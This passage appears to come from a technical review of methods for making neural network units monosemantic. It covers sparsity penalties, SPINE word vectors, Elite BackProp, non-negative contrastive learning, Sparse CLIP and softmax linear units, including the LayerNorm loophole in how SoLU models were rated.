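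*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes a small autoencoder with *n* features and *m* hidden units, where *m* is at least *n*. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Feature *i* has a list of weights $W_i$, one for each hidden unit, and the network uses the same weights to encode and decode. The hidden units have no ReLU and can be negative, while the outputs do have a ReLU. With an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, the loss is

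$$\sum_i \Big[ (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1 \Big]$$

The first term is smallest when each feature's weight vector has length 1. The second penalises features that interfere with each other's outputs, and the third is the L1 penalty.

The first and third terms together produce a race between the units. Leaving out a constant factor and ignoring interference, each non-zero weight changes in size at the rate

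$$(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The growth term is proportional to the weight, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow and the rest shrink. If λ = 0.01 and the squared length ‖W_i‖² is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows while one of 0.05 shrinks. Once the squared length reaches 0.95, the threshold is 0.2 and the weight of 0.15 begins to shrink. This continues until one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. This process takes time proportional to 1/λ, so a weaker penalty slows it down but gives the same kind of outcome.

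Units compete separately to represent each feature, so two features can end up on the same unit. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, which drives at least one of them off the unit. But if one weight is +1 and the other is −1, their product is −1, and the ReLU on the output turns it into zero, so the features don't interfere and no gradient separates them. The network reconstructs both features, and the L1 penalty is no higher than if each had its own unit.

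With *n* features and *m* units, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/*m* chance of sharing a unit, and half of these collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about *n*²/(4*m*). With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 in a layer of 256 units, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and four in a layer of 4,096. The experiments across this range followed the trend, and the constant of one quarter was fairly accurate. The layer would need more than 16,384 units, 64 times the number of features, to bring the expected number below one.

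The L1 penalty pushes each concept towards a single unit, but it does not ensure that each unit represents only one concept. The preliminary report notes that the penalty also gives this hidden layer its privileged basis, so the same pressure makes individual units meaningful and lets several features share one. Shi and colleagues add that noise can have a similar effect, and that the report's researchers observed the mechanism in trained models as well as in stylised settings.

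### Do the features have to be exclusive?

A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which two features never occur together. The reader predicted that if each feature appeared independently and often enough, polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero with enough training. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters and that its effect would be good to test, but they thought it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. The reader found this plausible but still wanted an experiment that varied how often features co-occur, which seems the right request.

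A rough calculation suggests that co-occurrence could keep two features from sharing a unit only if it acted early in training. If two features with weights +1 and −1 on the same unit are both present, the unit's activation is zero and the network outputs neither. Moving a small part ε of one feature onto an empty unit would improve the outputs only in proportion to ε², while the L1 penalty would rise in proportion to ε. For small ε the added penalty is larger than the improvement, so features that already share a unit would tend to keep sharing it. Occasional co-occurrence could still prevent this earlier, while both features have weight on several units.

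The use of opposite signs is a more serious limitation for these methods. After a ReLU, a unit cannot be +1 for one feature and −1 for another, so the output could not use the sign to tell them apart. The paper suggests that context could distinguish them instead, for example if one feature occurs only in cookery and the other only in law, and other parts of the network represent the subject. That seems likely in language models, which have a lot of information about context, but the counts above come from a model that used signs.

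Adding units is a poor remedy for incidental polysemanticity, because the number required grows with the square of the number of features. One suggested possibility is to split a unit into two copies. Halving their outgoing weights would keep the signal to the next layer the same, and adding a little noise to their incoming weights before further training might lead each copy to specialise in one feature. With an L1 penalty this could backfire, because the two copies would double the penalty until they diverged, and training might lower it by removing one of them.

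### Sparsity without a penalty

If sparse activation were enough to produce single-concept units, many ordinary transformers should already have them. Li and colleagues found that the base version of T5 becomes sparse without any constraint. About 50 per cent of its MLP neurons are active at the start of training, as expected with random weights, but by the end only 1.1 to 12.0 per cent are active, depending on the layer.

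A few neurons that are always active could produce such an average if the rest were dead. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how often each neuron in one layer was active across about 410,000 tokens. About 93.5 per cent were active less than a tenth of the time, a few were active about half the time, and none were dead. Wider models used a smaller percentage of their neurons on each input, but a larger number.

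This sparsity is less encouraging for interpretability because it can evidently arise without anything that corresponds to a concept. When Li and colleagues trained the image model ViT on photographs with completely random labels, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also emerged when the images were random pixels. They suggest that the likely cause is the dynamics of training, and they show for a simplified model that the first gradient steps push activations down.

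Li and colleagues did not examine what individual neurons respond to, so their results do not show how many are polysemantic. Not all ReLU models are as sparse as theirs. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the average neuron's activation was zero on only 54 per cent of tokens in random text, even after rounding to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The ReLU model that Cetin and colleagues trained without a penalty had about 16 per cent of its units active per token. A "dense" baseline with ReLU may therefore already be quite sparse, which matters when comparing it with a model trained to be sparse.

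The result does not hold literally for the smooth activation functions common in recent models. Li and colleagues replaced ViT's GeLU with ReLU so that they could count zeros, which lowered accuracy slightly, from 47.78 to 47.58 per cent. Cetin and colleagues' SiLU model had no zeros to count, although many of its activations could still be small. GeLU turns −3 into about −0.004, while SiLU turns it into −0.14, so how sparse such a model appears depends on the cut-off for "almost zero".

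### Penalising sharing itself

A penalty on sharing would have to compare the different inputs that activate the same unit. If we knew the features, we could present them one at a time, as Jermyn and colleagues did, and add the cost

$$\sum_i \sum_{j<l} h_i(F_j)\,h_i(F_l)$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is unit *i*'s response to feature *j* alone, after a ReLU. The cost is zero when each unit responds to at most one feature. A unit that responds at strength 1 to two features adds 1, whether or not those features ever occur together. Rescaling could reduce this cost just as it reduces an L1 penalty, so we would also need to control the size of the activations.

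Another possibility is to penalise overlap between feature directions. Toy-model studies measure the share of a dimension that feature *i* has to itself as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

This measure is 1/2 for each of two features with weights +1 and −1 on a single unit, and 1 for features at right angles. Like the orthogonality penalty, it does not by itself align features with units. Combining it with an L1 penalty strong enough to align every feature with one unit would be enough to produce single-concept units, because two features on the same axis cannot be at right angles. The network could then represent only as many features as it has units and would have to drop the rest.

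Both proposals require a list of features, which nobody has for a language model. Training could instead penalise a unit for activating on dissimilar inputs, as judged by a second model. But a unit for "text in English" activates on very dissimilar passages, so the penalty would discourage some single-concept units as well as mixed ones. Training might also reduce the penalty without making units respond to fewer concepts. Elhage and colleagues suspected something like this with softmax linear units, where LayerNorm, a later normalisation step, could recover features hidden in small activations.

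Some sharing of dimensions between features may be worth keeping. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share them because they are related. For example, a network might represent the days of the week in a common space because their order and cycle matter. A penalty on all overlap would discourage both kinds of sharing.

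Even a penalty that measured sharing perfectly would prevent it only if the penalty outweighed the reduction in task loss. In the earlier example with one spare unit, sharing lowered the loss by 2.76 nats on inputs from the two contexts. If those contexts make up one token in a thousand, the average gain is about 0.003 nats per token, and the penalty on the shared unit would have to exceed this for a dedicated unit to give a lower total loss.

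## What has been found in word vectors and image models?

Training a unit not to mix concepts requires a way to tell which inputs belong together. For word vectors and image models, there are rough substitutes for a list of features. People can judge whether a few words belong together, image datasets come with class labels, and two altered copies of one photograph show much the same things.

### Word vectors and the intrusion test

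A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word, fitted so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Two popular sets, GloVe and word2vec, have 300 numbers per word. The individual dimensions mean little to a reader. For example, the top words on one of the GloVe dimensions where "mathematics" scores highest are "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". This is unsurprising, because rotating all the vectors changes the numbers on each dimension but not the similarities between words.

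Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell proposed *non-negative sparse embeddings* in 2012. Their method factorises a table of how often words occur together, and requires each word's vector to have few non-zero entries and no negative ones. They ruled out negative entries because people describe a thing by a few properties it has. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

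Researchers often test such dimensions with *word intrusion*, a method first used on statistical models of topics in text. Suppose a dimension's four top words are "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum". The experimenter adds an intruder, such as "villages", which ranks in the bottom half of this dimension but near the top of another. People are then asked to pick the odd one out. They should find it easily if the dimension has a clear meaning, while someone guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

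In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) ran this test on 300 dimensions from each of six sets of vectors. Three paid workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Correct, from GloVe | Correct, from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| Sparse overcomplete word vectors (2015) | 1,000 | 28.2% | 41.8% |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 68.4% | 74.8% |

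The original vectors scored barely above chance. But at least two workers chose the same word on 76 per cent of the GloVe questions, compared with the 52 per cent expected from guessing. The workers often saw the same pattern in the words, but usually the wrong one. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that a unit means what they think it means.

### What SPINE adds to sparsity

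SPINE is a sparse autoencoder trained on finished word vectors, so its dimensions are latents and the original vectors stay as they were. Each activation $z_h$ lies between 0 and 1, because the activation function is a ReLU capped at 1. With $\bar z_h$ for a dimension's mean activation over the *N* words, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \sum_h \max(0,\ \bar z_h - 0.15)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_h z_h(x)\,(1 - z_h(x))$$

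The second term penalises a dimension whose mean activation exceeds 0.15. Unlike the KL penalty, it is zero for dimensions below the target, but it too constrains only the mean, so a dimension can avoid it by outputting 0.15 for every word. The third term adds 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, per word for such a dimension, and nothing for one that outputs 1 for 15 per cent of words and 0 for the rest. It pushes activations below 0.5 towards 0 and those above 0.5 towards 1, so it doesn't shrink strong activations as an L1 penalty does. Including the third term made the vectors 22 per cent sparser for GloVe and 67 per cent sparser for word2vec at similar reconstruction error.

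Replacing both terms with an L1 penalty worked less well, because reaching similar scores on an automatic measure of coherence required a coefficient so high that reconstruction got worse. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty is the same whether one dimension is zero for every word or two dimensions are each zero for half of the words.

SPINE's high scores can't be credited to sparsity alone, because the 2015 vectors in the table are also sparse and non-negative and have the same width, and together these three properties produced only a modest gain with word2vec and a very small one with GloVe. Some of the gap between SPINE and the 2015 vectors may be due to tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise the automatic coherence measure, which correlates with human judgement, but ran the older method with its recommended settings, which its developers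 had chosen for performance on word similarity. Coherence and interpretability also depended on width, falling with 500 dimensions and rising with 2,000 or more, though the wider vectors did much worse on other tasks.

At 1,000 dimensions, SPINE lost little performance. It beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks, such as classifying questions and news articles, but beat word2vec on only three. Both SPINE versions matched human ratings of word similarity less well than the original vectors did. SPINE also gave the classifiers more than three times as many inputs, which may explain some of the improvements.

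The intrusion test addresses concepts rather than classes, since nobody fixes the categories in advance, but it uses only the top four words. A dimension that used its full allowance with activations of 1 would be active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, and the test gives almost no information about the other 2,246. Encouragingly, the method can separate the senses of a word that has only one vector. For example, "remote" activates one SPINE dimension for villages and huts, another for mountainous and impoverished places, and a third for buttons and keyboards.

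### Filters trained class by class

In a convolutional network, a common design for image models, a *filter* is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, and its average response over those positions serves as the unit's activation. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, use class labels to decide which filters should be active. The method adds up each filter's activations on each class during training and calls the K filters with the highest totals that class's elite. It then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

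$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \notin E_{c_i}} \frac{D_j^{c_i}}{D_{(K)}^{c_i}}\, A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is filter *j*'s activation on image *i*, $c_i$ is the image's class, $E_{c_i}$ is that class's elite, $D_j^{c_i}$ is the filter's total on the class, and $D_{(K)}^{c_i}$ is the total of the elite's lowest member. This is an L1 penalty that exempts the elite. If the lowest elite total is 50, a filter with a total of 40 is penalised at 0.8λ and one with a total of 5 at 0.1λ, so the penalty mainly suppresses the filters that came closest to joining the elite.

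Kasioumis and colleagues started from VGG-16, an image network already trained on the ImageNet collection, and applied the penalty to its last convolutional layer. They used one dataset with three kinds of road scene and another with six kinds of animal. To measure interpretability, they marked each filter as on or off and trained a decision tree to predict the network's classifications from these values. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "A and C are on and B is off, so this is a highway". Fidelity is how often the tree's prediction matches the network's.

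| Dataset and training | Hoyer sparsity (0 to 1) | Filters used in the rules | Fidelity | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, ordinary | 0.56 | 44 | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| Roads, penalty on mean activation | 0.93 | 19 | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Roads, Elite BackProp | 0.93 | 12 | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Animals, ordinary | 0.45 | 54 | 57.7% | 86.5% |
| Animals, top-k selection | 0.48 | 48 | 71.2% | 91.9% |
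| Animals, Elite BackProp | 0.86 | 26 | 72.7% | 89.2% |

The amount of sparsity explains little of the improvement. On the road scenes, a penalty that ignored classes made activations just as sparse and gave the same number of rules, but those rules used more filters and were less faithful. On the animals, top-k selection barely changed the measured sparsity, yet its fidelity was close to Elite BackProp's and its accuracy was higher. Width and non-negativity cannot explain the differences, because every version used the same network with the same ReLUs.

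Rules that use few filters are easier to read, but they don't show that each filter stands for one thing. The elites of different classes can overlap by design, so that one filter for trees can be used for forest roads, highways and streets. A filter that responded to trees in one class and to lorries in another could also belong to both elites without penalty. Kasioumis and colleagues show pictures in which their filters pick out smaller and more consistent regions, but they did not ask people to judge them. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, also aim for compact rules. They attribute the accuracy lost in such rule sets to turning filters into on/off values after training, and propose a sparsity loss to avoid this.

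### Removing the freedom to rotate

*Contrastive learning* trains an image encoder without class labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the encoder *f* to give the copies similar vectors and other photographs dissimilar ones. One version of the loss is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big]$$

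where $x$ and $x^+$ are copies of the same photograph and $x^-$ comes from a random one. This loss depends only on inner products between vectors, so, as in a linear toy model, any rotation of the representation gives the same loss and individual units have no special meaning.

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a ReLU on the encoder's output, so no value is negative. Two vectors such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero even though both use both units, because the products cancel. Without negative values nothing can cancel, so two images have zero similarity only if no unit is active on both. Training the encoder to make unrelated images dissimilar therefore makes the vectors sparse, without a sparsity penalty.

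Unlike an L1 penalty, this loss also compares different inputs. Suppose there are two units and two concepts that never occur together. A unit that is never active alongside another contributes −2S + S² to the loss, where S is its mean squared activation. This contribution has a minimum of −1, at S = 1. Giving each concept its own unit can therefore achieve a loss of −2, while having both concepts share one unit and leaving the other idle achieves −1 at best. With only one unit, sharing it and reserving it for one concept can both achieve −1, so the loss favors separate units only when there are enough of them.

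Wang and colleagues prove that the non-negative solution is unique, apart from the order of the units, if there are as many units as underlying classes and each class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. Such images matter because they prevent rotation. If the data include the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), any small rotation makes an entry negative. But if the most extreme vectors are (0.9, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.9), the whole set can rotate by up to 26 degrees in either direction without any entry becoming negative, so neither unit is tied to one class.

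Their experiments on standard image collections found small gains in accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output reached 69.4 per cent, compared with 68.7 for ordinary contrastive learning. They also measured how much information each unit carries that the others lack. Multiplied by 100, this score rose from 0.79 to 5.93 for the top ten units but only from 0.47 to 0.48 on average across all units, so the improvement was confined to a minority of them. A unit could also score high by carrying unique information about two unrelated things.

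On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an encoder with a ReLU, which keeps activations non-negative, was compared with one that had an L1 penalty but no ReLU. With the ReLU, 69.65 per cent of activations were zero and accuracy was 88.6 per cent. With the L1 penalty, 0.03 per cent were zero and accuracy was 87.2 per cent, slightly below the 88.0 per cent of the unpenalised encoder. The comparison of zeros favours the ReLU, because a penalty rarely produces exact zeros without one. An encoder with both would have been a fairer test of what the penalty adds.

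### One class or one concept?

The main interpretability measure in this line of work is *class consistency*, the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives average scores for several encoders.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 10.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
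| Non-negative | 53.82% | 9.91% | 14.93% |
| Non-negative with top-k | 51.81% | 12.32% | 14.27% |

The ordinary encoder gets exactly the same score as a unit active on every image, presumably because its activations are almost never zero. It is therefore not a useful baseline, and its strongest activations might be more consistent than its score suggests. Adding top-k selection to the non-negative encoder made little difference, so most of the measured gain seems to come from non-negativity and the zeros it produces.

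A score of 14.93 per cent is well above 1 per cent but far below the 100 per cent that units would score if each responded to only one class. This doesn't show that the units are polysemantic, because the score also depends on how often they activate. With 100 equally common classes, a unit that is active on 10 per cent of images cannot score above 10 per cent. Units that respond to a concept several classes share, such as fur, also score lower, as they do on the class-selectivity index.

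Cui and colleagues treat such shared concepts as a problem for training. For example, a bird and an aeroplane may both appear against a blue sky, in which case the loss raises a "blue sky" unit when comparing two copies of the bird picture and lowers it when comparing the bird with the aeroplane. Their method adds a learned gate that can switch each unit off on each image, and a KL penalty that keeps most gates closed. It raised class consistency on ImageNet-100 from 14.93 to 36.14 per cent, and linear-classifier accuracy from 69.63 to 70.44. However, a variant that trained the gates differently reached only 11.66 per cent, so the gain depends on more than having sparse gates. The method gets closer to one class per unit partly by suppressing units like "blue sky", which many people would consider single concepts.

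### A sparse image-text encoder

CLIP, a widely used design from OpenAI, uses contrastive learning to train one encoder on pictures and another on their captions. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version from scratch at Meta on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Their two main changes were to add a ReLU to the output and widen it 72-fold, from 768 units to 55,296. About 0.66 per cent of the units are active on an input, compared with 0.47 per cent in a second version with a lower cap on the loss's scaling factor.

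Smaller experiments tested how the ReLU and the extra width each affected accuracy. At the normal width, adding the ReLU made the model worse at classifying images it had no specific training for. Extra width helped only with the ReLU, and every unit stayed active without the ReLU. Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 loss and top-k selection with k = 512. Both made activations very sparse from the start of training and ended with lower accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually. The researchers did not compare the interpretability of these variants, so the results don't show whether an L1 penalty or top-k selection would have given purer units.

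At full scale, average accuracy on six general image-classification benchmarks rose from 75.1 to 75.6 per cent, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.0 to 77.1 per cent. First-choice accuracy in finding the right image for a caption also fell, from 45.5 to 43.7 per cent. The wider output gave the image encoder 14 per cent more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from these parameters or from sparsity.

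They measured interpretability with the same kind of clarity score as *DUNE*, but averaged the similarity over every image with an activation above 0.001 instead of a unit's top 30, so weak activations count too. On 800,000 images from the training collection, the two sparse encoders scored 0.542 and 0.557, against 0.450 and 0.509 for two existing sparse autoencoders and 0.422 for the whole dataset. The autoencoders came from other CLIP models and had more latents active per image, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of building sparsity into training. They also computed the similarities with the original CLIP, which may favor units trained with the same kind of loss.

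Clarity doesn't depend on class labels, but it measures visual and semantic closeness rather than the number of concepts. One unit responds to British currency, buildings and food, which look different but share an obvious concept. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips, which are closely related but distinct. A third has "conjunctivitis" among its top words but also activates on some pictures of eye make-up.

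Captions provide a further check, because a unit's top words and top images should agree if it has one meaning. Qin and colleagues report that the two agree for most units, but give no figure. They also connected the encoder to a language model and asked it to name the main subject of 50,000 photographs. When they switched off the units that responded most to the correct label and raised those for another label, the answers moved away from the correct label and towards the other one. Raising many units strongly often made the answers incoherent. These units therefore influence the output in the expected direction, but the researchers did not check whether changing them also altered unrelated parts of a description.

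## What did softmax linear units show in large language models?

A *softmax linear unit* (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete, whereas the ReLU in *Sparse CLIP* switches each unit on or off independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU in *Softmax Linear Units* and tested it at Anthropic in language models with up to 50 billion parameters, about 25 times the size of the largest models that Cetin and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty.

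### A soft competition between neurons

Many transformers use GeLU, which is roughly $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own pre-activation. SoLU replaces it with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fractions are positive and add up to 1, so one neuron's fraction can grow only if others shrink. For the pre-activations (4, 1, 4, 1), the fractions are about 0.48 for each large entry and 0.02 for each small one. Multiplying each entry by its fraction gives (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). For (1, 1, 1, 1), every fraction is a quarter, so the output is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

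The second example shows why SoLU might push features to align with neurons. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has the same length as (1, 1, 1, 1), but SoLU turns it into (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which is almost three times as long as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the output for (1, 1, 1, 1). A feature therefore keeps more of its strength if it is represented by a single neuron.

Top-k selection with k = 2 would turn (4, 1, 4, 1) into (4, 0, 4, 0). SoLU has no k to choose and sets nothing exactly to zero, so weak neurons still receive some gradient. However, it also weakens strong activations when there are several of them, which top-k selection doesn't do. In a wide layer, SoLU can greatly weaken even a single strong activation. If one neuron has a pre-activation of 4 and 3,071 others are at zero, its softmax weight is under 2 per cent. The weight exceeds half only when the pre-activation is above about 8.

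### What it cost, and what LayerNorm repaired

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then eliminated this drop by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a vector of activations, directly after the SoLU.

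"Softmax Linear Units" compares SoLU models that had the extra LayerNorm with ordinary transformers, at sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the difference in loss was usually within 0.01 nats, on a total loss of 1.6 to 3. The SoLU model with 50 billion parameters matched an ordinary model 1.01 times its size. SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no consistent trend across the other tasks. Training was less than 1 per cent slower. The comparison may understate SoLU's performance, because the researchers used settings that had worked well for ordinary models and did not tune them for SoLU.

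### The blinded rating

"Softmax Linear Units" compared the interpretability of 60 random neurons from a SoLU model with that of 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, making 660 in all. Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that activated it strongly, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations.

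In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons were judged interpretable. With 240 neurons of each type, a gap of 25 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. With only 60 neurons of each type, that 9-point gap is about one standard error, so the result is compatible with no benefit in the largest model.

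Elhage and colleagues do not know why the gain shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot identify in two minutes, or that something about very deep models, or how they train, may weaken SoLU's effect. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. The first would be much better for SoLU, because the neurons could still represent single concepts that raters failed to recognize.

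The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the improvement may not be due to competition in the softmax. This result also comes from one sample of 60 neurons, and the margin of error is about as large as the gap between this model's score and either of the other two.

One rater found a larger effect than the other two, judging about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons interpretable instead of 40, but the same 60 per cent of SoLU neurons. This rater had a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the benefit might be larger under a stricter definition. But SoLU also shrinks small activations, which gives a strict rater less to object to. For example, suppose one neuron in a layer of four has a pre-activation of 2 for one feature and 1.5 for another, while the other three neurons are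 at zero. SoLU gives 1.42 and 0.90, so the weaker response falls from 75 to 63 per cent of the stronger one. It would be highlighted more faintly, although the neuron still responds to both features.

### Neurons the method made easier to find

The researchers also explored SoLU models informally. They found neurons in the first MLP layer easy to understand, after making almost no progress with early layers in ordinary models. Three early neurons respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Others distinguish "<" in Python code from "<" in web pages. Middle layers have more abstract neurons, including one that responds to numbers only when they count people. In late layers, some neurons help spell out words. For example, one activates on "n" and makes "app" more likely to follow, as in "nappies".

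"Softmax Linear Units" also examines a one-layer model, where an interpretation can be checked against the neuron's effect on the output as well as the examples that activate it most. One neuron responds to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights make such strings more likely and common English words less likely, as a base64 detector's should. This is stronger evidence than a quick rating, but it doesn't show what else might activate the neuron weakly.

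Some neurons also seemed to split into more specific ones as models grew. A neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model corresponded to several in a larger one, each for a particular hexadecimal character. The neurons in both models could pass a test for single-concept neurons, so counting such neurons is a poor way to measure how specific their concepts are.

### How LayerNorm lets spread-out features through

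LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift, which we can ignore here. The division gives every vector the same overall size, so if SoLU has made a vector small, LayerNorm makes it large again.

Suppose a layer of four neurons represents one feature as (2, 0, 0, 0), using only the first neuron, and another as (1, 1, −1, −1), using all four. Both vectors have length 2.

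| Feature present | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread out | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (3, 1, −1, −1) | (2.56, 0.12, −0.02, −0.02) | (1.73, −0.50, −0.62, −0.62) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature raises the first neuron only to 0.44, compared with 1.42 for the aligned feature. Someone looking at the neuron's strongest activations would see only the aligned feature. LayerNorm then restores the spread-out pattern to full strength before it reaches the next layer.

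When both features are present, the result is almost the same as for the aligned feature alone, and the spread-out one is nearly lost. This matches Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features, in which the features that aren't aligned have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present. This loss might do little harm to a network's performance if the features seldom occur together.

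The algebra makes the loophole plainer. The softmax divides every entry by the same sum, and LayerNorm ignores any factor common to all entries, so

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\big(x \odot e^{x}\big)$$

where ⊙ again means multiplying entry by entry. The sum that makes the neurons compete has no effect on what the model computes. It affects only the activations between the two steps, which are the ones the raters saw. Some competition survives, because the exponential exaggerates differences between neurons and LayerNorm divides by a quantity that depends on all of them. But a small activation before LayerNorm doesn't mean a small effect on the model, which removes much of the reason for ignoring weak activations.

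### Evidence for the loophole

Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features by collecting examples across each neuron's full activation range, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the interpretation after LayerNorm than before it, especially where the neuron was only slightly active.

One researcher then examined a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when the words describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, again at low activations. His judgements could be biased, because he worked informally and knew which examples came from before or after LayerNorm, but the researchers thought the difference was too striking to be due to bias alone.

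The recovery in performance is further, though indirect, evidence for superposition. If superposition is useful, blocking it should hurt a model and allowing it again should help, and both happened. Elhage and colleagues call this the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for preferring superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity. But they had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it may have improved performance in those ways too.

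Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in a one-layer SoLU model in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They searched for neurons that had low activation before LayerNorm but a large effect on the loss when switched off after it, and found no distinct group of them. They also looked for tokens on which the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm amplified these no more than random tokens.

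This is weak evidence against the loophole. Bagiński and colleagues wrote their report at a hackathon, warn that they did not check the results carefully, and consider the question unresolved. The first search also seems poorly suited to the hypothesis. If a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each contributes little, so no single weak neuron has to have a large effect.

### Why the rating was a poor guide

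Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper. They had hoped that neurons that look monosemantic at high activations would tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when models are designed to make large activations look monosemantic. The examples that activate a neuron most can still reveal the feature it represents most strongly, but they now think judging neurons by these examples is probably a bad guide for building monosemantic models.

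SoLU directly affects what the raters judged, which was how clean a neuron's top activations looked. In an ordinary model, clean top activations might indicate that a neuron represents one concept. SoLU can produce them by moving other features into weaker activations, so the score can improve even if the neuron responds to as many features as before. The increase from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore good evidence that SoLU makes more neurons easy to label from their top examples, but much weaker evidence that it makes them monosemantic.

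*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a more recent paper, suggests that this problem is not limited to SoLU. It compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, and scored them by how easily examples of different units could be told apart. Neurons did about as well as latents when the examples came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

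### What became of the approach

Anthropic's researchers later trained models in which neurons typically activated alone, but this did not remove polysemanticity either. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues had returned to a model with an ordinary ReLU layer and were using sparse autoencoders. They rated each unit across its whole range of activation, which addresses the weakness of the SoLU rating.

SoLU did not become a standard design. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats SoLU as an earlier attempt whose loophole suggests that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place. It presents this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

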